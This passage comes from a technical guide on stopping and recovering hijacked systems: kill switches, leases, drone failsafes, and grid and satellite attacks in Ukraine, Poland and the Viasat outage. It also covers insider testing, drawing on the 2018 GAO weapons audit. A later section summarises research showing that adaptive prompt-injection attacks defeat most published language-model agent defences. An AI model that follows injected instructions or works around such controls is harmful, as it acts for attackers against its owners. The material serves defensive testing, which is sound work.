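| Local button | A person on site, and a direct connection to the power or the motor | Not from a distance, unless software reads the button |
| Cutting the power | Access to the supply, and no battery that takes over | Not from a distance, unless the supply has remote controls |
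| Revoking credentials | Services that check each request against an up-to-date list | Only if the system holds other credentials or can issue itself new ones |
| Lease that expires | An enforcer outside the system, with its own clock | Only by renewing the lease or taking over the enforcer |

A command over the normal channel is worth trying first because it is quick, but the owner can't rely on it. A software agent's "stop" button can easily be mistaken for a stronger control when it only adds a message to the agent's conversation. The model still has to act on that message, and an injected instruction may prevent that. A button that ends the agent's process from outside works regardless of what the model has read.

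Local buttons can also be vulnerable if they rely on software. The key switches on the controllers in the Triton attack gave little protection because software interpreted their position. An emergency stop should break the circuit directly.

Stopping an agent may not stop everything it started. It may have scheduled a task for midnight, launched a second agent or left messages in a queue. Revoking its credentials stops whatever depends on them, but some services accept an access token until it expires, even after the owner revokes it. The owner should find out before an emergency how long these tokens last.

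### Leases

A lease is permission to operate that expires unless a separate service renews it, so it runs out even if the attacker blocks every message from the owner. The other five methods need an order or a person to reach the system, or the services it uses, in time.

Suppose a hijacked agent takes 10 actions a second and a detector raises the alarm after 5 minutes. If a person stops the agent 10 minutes later, it will have taken

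10 × (300 + 600) = 9,000 actions

Now suppose the agent has a 60-second lease, and the renewal service stops renewing it as soon as the alarm sounds. The agent can then act for at most another minute, so it takes no more than

10 × (300 + 60) = 3,600 actions

The lease saves time only because the service stops renewing it without waiting for a person. If the service kept renewing until someone had examined the alarm, the agent could run for 16 minutes and take 9,600 actions, more than with a direct stop. With automatic expiry, however, every false alarm halts the agent until someone clears it, so the method suits decoys and other tripwires that rarely raise false alarms.

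Shortening the lease can help only a little in this example, because 3,000 of the 3,600 actions happen before the alarm. A 10-second lease would still allow 3,100 actions. Limiting the agent to one action a second, without shortening the lease, would reduce the total to 360.

The mail server, database or other service that the agent uses should check whether the lease is still valid, because a hijacked agent could skip its own check. The renewal service should also require more than valid credentials, such as the absence of alarms or a person's confirmation that the task is still going on, because the hijacker will have valid credentials too.

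A lease also creates a new way to attack the system, because anyone who can jam or cut the link to the renewal service can make the lease run out without hijacking anything. A longer lease tolerates longer outages but gives a hijacker more time. The table assumes that the agent requests renewal a third of the way through the lease and that detection still takes 5 minutes.

| Length of lease | Outage it always survives | Most actions a hijacked agent can take |
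|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 3,150 |
| 1 minute | 40 seconds | 3,600 |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 39,000 |

A 10-minute lease is therefore no better against this hijack than a person who takes 10 minutes to respond. Short leases suit an agent in a data centre, where the link to the renewal service is hard to disrupt. A drone's radio link is much easier to jam, so its owner must accept either more interruptions or a longer lease.

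The owner can ease this choice by giving different powers different leases. An office agent could lose the ability to make payments after a minute without renewal but keep the ability to read the calendar for a day. An armed drone could lose permission to fire but continue flying. An enemy could still disarm that drone by jamming its renewals, and armed forces that expect jamming may find this unacceptable. They could instead set a lease before launch that covers the whole mission, but then they couldn't withdraw it during the flight.

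### Choosing what happens when the link is lost

Switching off an email assistant rarely hurts anyone, but switching off a physical system can. A sewage pump that stops can cause a flood, and a multicopter whose motors stop will fall. The owner of a physical system therefore has to decide in advance which state is safe, and for an aircraft the safe state may change during a flight.

PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* describes the autopilot's most drastic stop, which turns off all the controllers at once and sets the outputs to preset values that can open a parachute or inflate an airbag. The autopilot has no information about which safety devices the owner has fitted, and nobody can reverse a termination in flight. A message from the ground station can trigger termination, and a stranger can send the same message if the drone does not require signed messages.

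Lost-link behaviour is what a system does automatically when its control channel is lost. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the owner sets how long the drone waits after losing its data link and what it does next. Each choice suits some flights but also gives some advantage to an attacker who deliberately jams the link.

| Response | When it is reasonable | What a jammer could achieve |
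|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The route is short and someone checked it before launch | The owner cannot call the drone back |
| Hold position | Outages are brief | The drone waits in place and uses up its battery |
| Return to launch | The position is reliable and the way home is clear | The mission ends, and false satellite signals could lead the drone elsewhere |
| Land at once | The ground is safe along the whole route | The jammer influences where it lands and may be able to take it |
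| Stop the motors | Nobody is below, or the drone has a parachute | The drone comes down near a place the jammer chose |

Jamming several signals together can produce a more severe response than jamming one. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that if two failures would trigger different actions, the autopilot takes the more severe one. For example, if one failure would trigger a return and another a landing, the drone lands. Owners can test such combinations in PX4's simulation.

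For many drones, a sequence of responses is better than any single one. The drone could hold its position for 30 seconds in case the link comes back, then fly to the nearest of several landing sites chosen before launch. Commands sent during the flight should not be able to change those sites.

A hijack over the command link won't trigger a drone's ordinary lost-link behaviour, because the attacker's messages keep the link active. A lease can fill this gap by triggering the same sequence when it expires. If renewals must be signed with a key that the ground station does not hold, an attacker at the ground station can send commands but can't keep the lease from expiring.

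As with a geofence, the component that ends a flight should be separate from the one that might be hijacked. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a small second processor that terminates the flight if it loses communication with the main flight computer. This protects people on the ground if the flight software crashes. Hijacked software could keep communicating normally, so the second processor needs another trigger, such as an expired lease or a geofence breach.

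### The Viasat outage

On 24 February 2022, thousands of wind turbines lost their remote link at almost the same time, and their lost-link behaviour was to keep generating. They lost it because an attacker had disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat, around the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there, the attacker sent many modems at once legitimate management commands that overwrote data they needed to connect.

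The German manufacturer Enercon used the network to monitor and control turbines. According to a company statement in the trade publication REVE, 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts were affected. They kept running in automatic mode, in which each turbine regulates itself. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other means of communication.

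If the turbines had been designed to stop whenever they lost contact, the attacker could have taken up to 11 gigawatts off the grid by disabling modems. Continuing to run was the right choice for these turbines, but Enercon could not have stopped one remotely if something else had gone wrong. Restoring contact took weeks, and REVE's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon passed that mark only by 19 April, with service teams working around the clock. Viasat said a factory reset could fully restore a modem, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because replacing a modem was often quickest.

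### The kill switch as a target

Any remote stop is a control channel that an attacker could use, and some attackers only want to stop the system. NICTA, the Australian research organisation that developed the seL4 kernel, demonstrated the risk with two drones in 2014. A malicious ground station sent each drone a command to stop its flight software. As Vice reported, the ordinary commercial drone accepted the command and fell to the ground. The drone running NICTA's software kept flying, flashed its lights to warn its pilot and moved away.

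Linux Pro Magazine's *Drone Brain Goes Open Source* (2014) reported the release of the seL4 kernel's code that July. Because seL4 does not evaluate commands, other software on the drone must have detected the attack. The demonstration is good evidence that a drone can reject a rogue station's stop command, but it does not show what would happen if the drone's own station sent the command after a hijack.

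Someone other than a system's owner may also control its kill switch. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. One was new and made by the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer Yutong could access its bus's battery and power-supply controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus tested, made by VDL, could not receive software updates remotely, so VDL had no such access. Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet.

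Yutong disputes the conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company called remote control "technically impossible". It said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not control of the vehicle. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company that cannot steer a bus may still be able to cut its power, but they conflict over what an update can reach. Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's own wording is more cautious and does not describe anyone stopping a bus this way.

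For a security team, the connection used to update Yutong's buses matters more than the argument over Yutong's intentions, because an attacker who took over the update service could misuse it too. Ruter's experts found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the provider has since fixed them. Ruter is also adding a firewall and a delay that lets its staff inspect updates before they reach a bus. Both are fairly easy to add because only one connection links the bus's critical functions to the outside world. However, the delay would also hold up urgent security fixes.

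Owners can make a kill switch less attractive to attackers by limiting what one stolen key can do. The key that stops a vehicle should not also steer it, and each vehicle should have its own key. Suppose a city has 300 buses, and a dispatcher may stop five an hour without a second person's approval. An attacker who takes over the dispatcher's account could stop 10 buses in two hours instead of all 300. If the whole fleet were hijacked, the dispatcher would need that approval quickly, so someone who can give it should always be on duty.

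The command should also do no more than necessary. Preventing a bus from starting again after its next stop is safer than cutting its power on a motorway, and an attacker would gain less from misusing the command.

### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies to black out parts of the country. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause a power cut. The US government later attributed it to Russian state hackers.

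E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by security specialists with the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, traces the attack to emails sent to office staff at least six months earlier. The emails carried Word and Excel files that installed malicious software called BlackEnergy 3 if the recipient agreed to run the files' built-in code. The attackers stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections to get from the office networks to the control networks. Those connections appear to have required only a username and password. The attackers then had months to learn how three different control systems worked.

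At about 3.30 p.m. on the day of the attack, staff saw their cursors start to move by themselves. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the intruders opened circuit breakers at one substation after another and changed passwords so that the operators could not log back in. The intruders attacked all three companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

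The usual count is at least 27 substations, but the true number must be higher because one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported losing 30.

The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair:

- They corrupted the software of the converters that pass commands from the control room to the substations. Even an operator who regained a workstation could not have closed the breakers remotely.
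- They wiped computers with a program called KillDisk.
- They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. One control centre lost its backup power during the blackout, and its staff could no longer see the state of their network.
- They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not get through.

Crews were still able to restore power by going to the substations, switching the equipment from automatic to manual and closing the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The control systems took far longer to recover. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-affected companies ran their power networks manually for months because they could not trust their computers.

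A circuit breaker is a kill switch for a power line, meant to disconnect equipment when it becomes dangerous. The attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers, which worked as designed. E-ISAC and SANS stress that neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk could have caused it alone. A company that removed the malware the day before would still have been vulnerable, because the attackers had working passwords.

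The companies could stop and restart the system with hand-operated breakers that the attackers could not reach, which is the main reason the blackout was short. They were also lucky that the day was unusually mild for December, so people were in less danger from the cold. SANS warns that utilities with more automation may be unable to restore large areas this way. An owner who plans to rely on manual operation therefore needs enough people who know how to do it and equipment that still has a manual setting.

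CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, recommends planning for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. Such a plan can't depend on the system's screens to show what is happening or on its commands to shut the process down.

### Poland's energy sites in 2025

Ten years later, attackers hit Poland's energy sector in a similar way but did much less damage. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national cybersecurity response team, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacks came on 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather.

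At each wind or solar farm, the attackers got in through a firewall that accepted remote logins without a second proof of identity. They then damaged the controllers that connect the site to the grid operator, often after logging in with the default password. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly. They also reset other communication devices, changed their passwords and gave them unusable network addresses to slow repairs.

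The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped. At the heat plant, a file-destroying program had started on more than 100 computers when security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it.

The methods resemble those used in Ukraine, including the effort to delay repairs. The main difference is that nobody opened the breakers, and electricity keeps flowing when a control system fails unless something disconnects the line. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation at the farms. The owners therefore can't credit their defences for the mild result, which depended on equipment that ran without a link and on what the attackers did or failed to do.

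A smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, did have to stop its turbine. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attack to one of the wind farms. The attacker went from the farm's mobile router into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. A controller at the heat plant was on the same network and still had its default password. The attacker used that controller to explore the plant for a week.

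On the morning of the 29th, the attacker switched several industrial controllers to STOP mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. This shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. The attacker caused the shutdown with a mode that exists so that engineers can halt a controller safely.

The operators erased the controllers, reloaded their programs from backups and got the plant running again quickly. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the repairs began at about 7.30 a.m., and the attacker stayed in the network until about 10.10. For more than two and a half hours, the attacker could have stopped the controllers again or damaged any backups within reach.

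The staff had at first blamed a contractor working on site, as the council in Maroochy did, so they had no reason to look for an intruder. Erasing the controllers also destroyed their logs. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened, relying partly on the mobile operator's records and on a router log that survived a reset by chance.

### Taking the system back

These incidents suggest an order for recovery. Where lives depend on the process, operators should first bring it under local or manual control.

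1. **Isolate the system.** Cut every control channel, including the supplier's connection and links to neighbouring machines, and do it from equipment the attacker does not control. Check first what the system will do when it loses its link. Isolation comes before repair, because an attacker who is still connected can undo the repair.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, disks and working memory before anyone resets anything. Turning a computer off erases its working memory, so pause a virtual machine and save its state instead. For a language-model agent, keep the conversation, the record of its tool calls and every document it read, since one of them probably contains the attacker's instructions.
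3. **Revoke the credentials.** Include every password or key the system could read, as well as its own, and end any sessions that are still open. Issue the replacements only to clean machines. At a Polish manufacturer attacked on the same day, the intruders had programmed a firewall to retrieve a privileged user's password every week and send it to them. Changing the password on that firewall would have given them the new one.
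4. **Rebuild from a known-good copy.** E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping protected copies of control programs and device software, with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the installers. The copy has to predate the intrusion. In Ukraine the attackers had access for at least six months, so a backup from the previous week could have restored their changes too.
5. **Clear stored memory.** Delete the agent's saved notes, or restore them from before the hijack, and move the email that caused it out of the agent's reach. On a drone, delete saved routes, boundaries and landing sites, and load them again from a trusted source.
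6. **Return the system with reduced authority.** An email assistant might only read and summarise for the first week, then send messages with a person's approval, and later send to known contacts by itself. A plant might accept commands from its own control room before it reconnects the supplier.

Preserving evidence can conflict with restoring service. A plant that heats 50,000 people's homes in December can't stay shut down while investigators copy every controller. Spare controllers solve much of this problem, because staff can install them and leave the originals untouched. The number of spares should be based on an attack that hits every device of one type, as with Viasat's modems, rather than on the usual rate of breakdowns. Sending logs continuously to a separate machine also helps, since a reset then destroys only the local copy.

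Restoring an exact copy of the old system also restores the weakness that let the attacker in. The owner should fix that weakness before reconnecting anything, and check every other site that uses the same passwords or settings. Sometimes nobody can identify the weakness. The installer of the wind farm's router had changed its default password, and CERT Polska could not establish how the attacker got the new one. The owner should then assume that the attacker can get in again, and treat everything that comes through that device as untrusted.

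## Testing the controls from the inside

To find out whether a control works after a hijack, the owner has to give testers the access a hijacker would have. The owner then measures what the testers can reach, how long they go unnoticed, and whether the staff can stop them and restore the system.

In many security tests, the testers start outside the system and try to break in. If they fail, the owner learns something about the outer defences, but the inner ones remain untested. Starting inside avoids this problem. In the HACMS programme, for example, the testers received full control of a helicopter's camera software before they tried to escape from it.

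Where a tester should start depends on the system. A drone test could start at the pilot's control station with a valid signing key, and a pumping station test could start at an engineer's laptop. For an email assistant, the tester can take the place of the language model and choose every action, using the agent's own account. This test doesn't measure how often a malicious email would hijack the model, which needs a separate test. It also bypasses the model's refusals, so anything that stops the tester must be a control outside the model.

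Averages can hide failures in these tests. Suppose a hijacked system needs an hour to do harm, and staff notice nine simulated hijacks after 2 minutes each and a tenth after 3 hours. The average detection time is about 20 minutes, but the tenth hijack would have succeeded. The owner should therefore look at the slowest result as well as the average.

### The 2018 audit of US weapons

The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) October 2018 audit of US weapon systems is probably still the fullest public account of what testers can do inside them. Its findings are old, and many of the weapons have changed since.

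The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests the Pentagon ran on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers, National Security Agency officials and staff from nine major weapons programmes. They chose the programmes to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems, so the nine are not a representative sample.

In nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years, testers found flaws serious enough to endanger the weapon's mission. They mostly used simple tools. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online.

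One system kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders, so a test from outside alone would have made it look secure. Another limited what each user could do by role, as least privilege requires, but did not encrypt its internal messages. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password in those messages and log in as the administrator, so the role limits gave little protection.

Once inside, testers could often move through a system and gain more authority. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched what the operators saw and interfered with the system to see how they would react. Another team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third team copied 100 gigabytes of data.

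One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately conspicuous and still went undetected. When a team briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, the operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes.

Some of the equipment did detect the testers. In one system the intrusion alarm correctly identified their activity, but it was always "red", so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In others, the logs recorded what the testers did, but nobody read them. An owner who tested only the detection software would have recorded each case as a success.

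When operators failed to notice an attack, the testers told them about it to test their response too. In one case the operators detected the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Programme officials said that they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. In a different test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

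### The dispute over realism

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They pointed to the controls they had installed. Some officials whose weapons had been tested questioned the results, saying that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have and had asked the programme for design details.

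Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this objection. They replied that a real adversary has more time and money than a test team, and that the extra access helps make up for the difference. A determined adversary could spend months or years on a system, while most of the assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system.

The officials' objection doesn't apply to a test of what happens after a hijack, because a hijacker by definition has the access that the testers start with. It would be valid if the tests were meant to estimate how likely a break-in is, since a team that starts with a password can't measure how hard the password is to steal.

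The tests were also easier to withstand than a real attack. Testers generally looked for the quickest way in rather than every flaw. They seldom imitated the most capable attackers and generally left out special components such as industrial control systems. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. In other tests they had to simulate the weapon's outside connections. A clean result in such a test would not show that the off-limits parts were secure.

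GAO's audit described individual flaws, such as the password guessed in nine seconds, without counting how many systems had each one. GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether the owners later fixed the flaws. Some flaws may have disappeared before the weapons entered service. GAO's only general statement about how many programmes had serious flaws is "nearly all", which covers only programmes the Pentagon had tested.

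### US weapons testing since 2018

The evidence since then is mixed. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported that the Pentagon's testers were finding its networks harder to breach, but that its defences were not improving faster than its adversaries. A year later, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) warned in its *Cyber Assessments* of a widening gap between its red teams and the attackers that hostile states employ. That warning supports the testers' side of the dispute over realism. In the 2023 financial year, DOT&E reported that fairly simple cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

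In 2021 GAO found that the programmes it reviewed were doing or planning more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier ones had. It also found that three of five contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so a buyer who leaves out security may have to pay extra for it later. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to issue guidance on including cybersecurity requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish its guidance, which will also cover the Marines, by the end of the 2028 financial year.

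Testing seems to have slipped again since. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track meant to take no more than five years, 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several others planned to test later, including the Air Force's programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, which plans two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Flaws are harder to fix by then because less time and money remain before the aircraft enters service.

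The testers' latest results are better than earlier ones, but they cover too few systems to establish an improvement. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 6 of the 12 systems it could judge were survivable, 4 were not and 2 were only partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) were survivable. If the underlying rate were still 30 per cent, 6 or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about one time in eight. The ratings also cover physical threats such as missiles, and the mix of weapons changes from year to year.

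DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. As in the 2018 audit, the limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. An attacker would not respect those limits, so the system's owner should treat anything off limits to testers as untested.

The testing office has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment programme went from 10 posts to 5, then up to 9. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, though part of that drop came from combining entries on the list. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the staff cuts limit the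 "depth and breadth" of oversight.

The record is now harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the same website on 17 August and published its own copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the defence secretary about the removal (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

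Removing the links to the annual reports protects little, because the reports were unclassified and had been public for years, and it makes the Pentagon's progress harder to check. Details of a weapon's flaws can help an enemy, which is a good reason to keep some results secret, but the annual reports never contained the detailed results. DOT&E keeps its cyber findings on the F-22 fighter, for example, in a classified report.

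A larger gap is that GAO's later reports cover contracts, staffing and the timing of tests, but not how far testers got or how long they went unnoticed. The public therefore can't tell whether a repeat of the 2018 audit would find fewer serious failures. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders are now working to secure older hardware, but this effort alone doesn't show that the hardware has become more secure.

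### Fixed and adaptive attacks on software agents

Many published tests of language-model agents use attacks that are too weak. A fixed attack comes from a list written before the test, often before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack in response to the defence until it works or the attacker gives up.

Defences tend to do well against fixed attacks for two reasons. Developers may have used the same or very similar attacks to build the defence. Also, a fixed attack doesn't change when it fails, whereas a real attacker would try something else.

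*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences add warnings to the model's instructions, some train the model on examples of attacks, some scan text for signs of an attack, and others use a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

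*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks using few resources, later tested ten defences and found a similar but smaller effect. The table compares four defences on the same kind of task.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
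| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with GPT-4o mini | Scans text for injected instructions | 0% | 28.0% | *AutoDojo* |

PIGuard shows how much the result depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked it successfully 71 per cent of the time, using more computing power and feedback from the detector. The 28 per cent in the table is therefore what an attack with fairly modest resources achieved, not the most an attacker could achieve.

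People were the most successful attackers. Nasr and colleagues organised a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke the defence in every scenario of a selected set, while an automated search broke it in 69 per cent. An owner who relies on automated tests alone will miss some attacks that a person would find.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all. They also point out that a detector can still be useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Some of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content, which is a different problem from a hijack.

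All 12 defences rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. None limits the agent's permissions from outside, so the study is not evidence against such limits. *AutoDojo* found that some defences, especially those that control the system around the model, still gave protection against adaptive attacks.

Progent, a defence outside the agent, blocks tool calls that its policy does not allow. Its developers attacked the language model that updates the policy and simulated a user who approves every change. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), they reported attack success rates of only about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. That is encouraging, but developers are not the best people to test their own defence, since they may overlook a weakness in testing that they also overlooked when building it.

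The same paper describes a useful design for an independent test. Testers run the same set of tasks three times: without the defence, with the defence against standard attacks, and with the defence against attacks adapted to it. The first run shows that the attacks work. The difference between the second and third shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not adapting. The adapted attacks target the part of Progent that relies on a language model, because the rest follows fixed rules. Owners can test any defence that combines fixed rules with a language model in the same way, and spend most of their effort on the parts that depend on the model's judgement.

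These tests are still necessary even though models have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes a group of agents that share notes while they search for attacks. The models under test still followed injected instructions. The search worked less well when weaker models ran it, which suggests that attacks will improve as models do, and that a good test result will become outdated even if the system's owner changes nothing.

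The same researchers used harmless goals for some of their attacks. Testers who use only obviously harmful goals may mistake a model's ability to recognise harm for resistance to hijacking.

Testers should also check the outcome directly, for example by looking for a test file in the outside mailbox that was meant to receive it. Nasr and colleagues warn that language models used as graders can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

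### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to hijack an agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3 per cent.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

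For 100 attempts, *p* is 2.95 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. For more than about 30 attempts, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation of *p*.

A rate of 3 per cent may sound low, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts of their own would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Even if all 100 attempts in a test fail, an attacker might still be almost certain to hijack the system with another 100. The true success rate may be much lower than the upper limit, but the test gives no reason to assume so. One success in the 100 attempts would raise that limit to about 4.7 per cent.

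| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The number of tests needed grows quickly if the attacker is persistent. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has no more than a 5 per cent chance of success, an owner would need to run about 58,000 test attacks without the defence failing once. Few owners can run that many. It is usually easier to limit what a successful hijack could do and how many attempts a stranger can make. For instance, an owner could restrict how many messages from unknown senders the agent reads in a day.

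The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten different attacks, each repeated ten times with the same result every time. The testers then have only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent. Testing slightly reworded versions of one attack causes a similar problem.

Even if the attempts are independent, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. If one hundred attacks from an old list fail, that is very little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who studies it and writes something new. This weakness is more serious than the sample size, and more attempts from the same list will not fix it.

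Repetition matters less for controls that follow fixed rules. If a mail server blocks every message to an outside address, testers learn almost nothing from the hundredth message to that address that they didn't learn from the first. They should instead try every way a message could leave, such as a calendar invitation or a shared folder, and repeat the test when someone changes the settings.

The same formula applies to alarms. If staff detect all 20 simulated hijacks, they could still be missing nearly 14 per cent of hijacks of that kind.

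### A test plan

The plan below assumes the inventory of paths and actions is complete. Each test starts after the hijack, and testers use harmless stand-ins for damage, such as a marked file with nothing secret in it or a payment to an account the owner controls.

| Control | Tester's starting position | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account, with the tester choosing each action | Try to use data and tools that the task does not need, and to widen the account's permissions | Every attempt fails |
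| Second approval | The same account | Alter an action after someone has approved it, and try to use the approval twice | Only the approved action happens, and only once |
| Monitor and sandbox | Full control of everything inside the sandbox | Try to reach a marked file and a test server outside, including through permitted services | The tester reaches neither, and the attempts appear in an outside log |
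| Geofence | The operator's terminal, and then simulated false positions | Order the vehicle across the boundary, and try to change the boundary | The vehicle stays inside, and the boundary does not change |
| Safety system and physical limits | The main controller, connected to a simulated process | Order the worst combination of actions in the inventory | The process stays within safe limits |
| Tripwires | The hijacked system, without warning to the staff | Carry out the worst actions with stand-ins, once quickly and once slowly | Someone responds before the harm would have occurred |
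| Kill switch and lease | The hijacked system, with the tester ignoring requests to stop | Ask staff to stop it, then repeat the test with the normal link blocked | All activity ends within the time allowed, including scheduled tasks |
| Recovery | Access long enough to leave harmless changes in settings, notes and backups | Ask staff to restore the system | No marked change remains, and service returns on time |

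The owner should test least privilege and the kill switch first. Both tests usually take little effort, and a working kill switch makes the later tests safer. If a control depends on a model's judgement, people who know how the defence works should make many varied attempts to get past it. For other controls, testers should cover every path at least once.

Testing can itself cause damage. In the 2018 audit, one team had to stop for safety reasons after only scanning a weapon system, and a scan is among the first things an attacker would do. Testers should therefore use spare equipment or a copy where they can, and someone outside the test should be able to stop it. They should use a bench simulator to feed a geofence false positions, because broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals could mislead other people's aircraft and ships.

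A copy of the system may lack a forgotten maintenance connection that makes the real one vulnerable, and its operators know that nothing is at stake. The owner should confirm the most important results on the real system at a quiet time, with only a few managers aware of the test. If staff haven't noticed the testers by an agreed deadline, the managers can tell them, as the Pentagon's testers did, and then measure the response separately.

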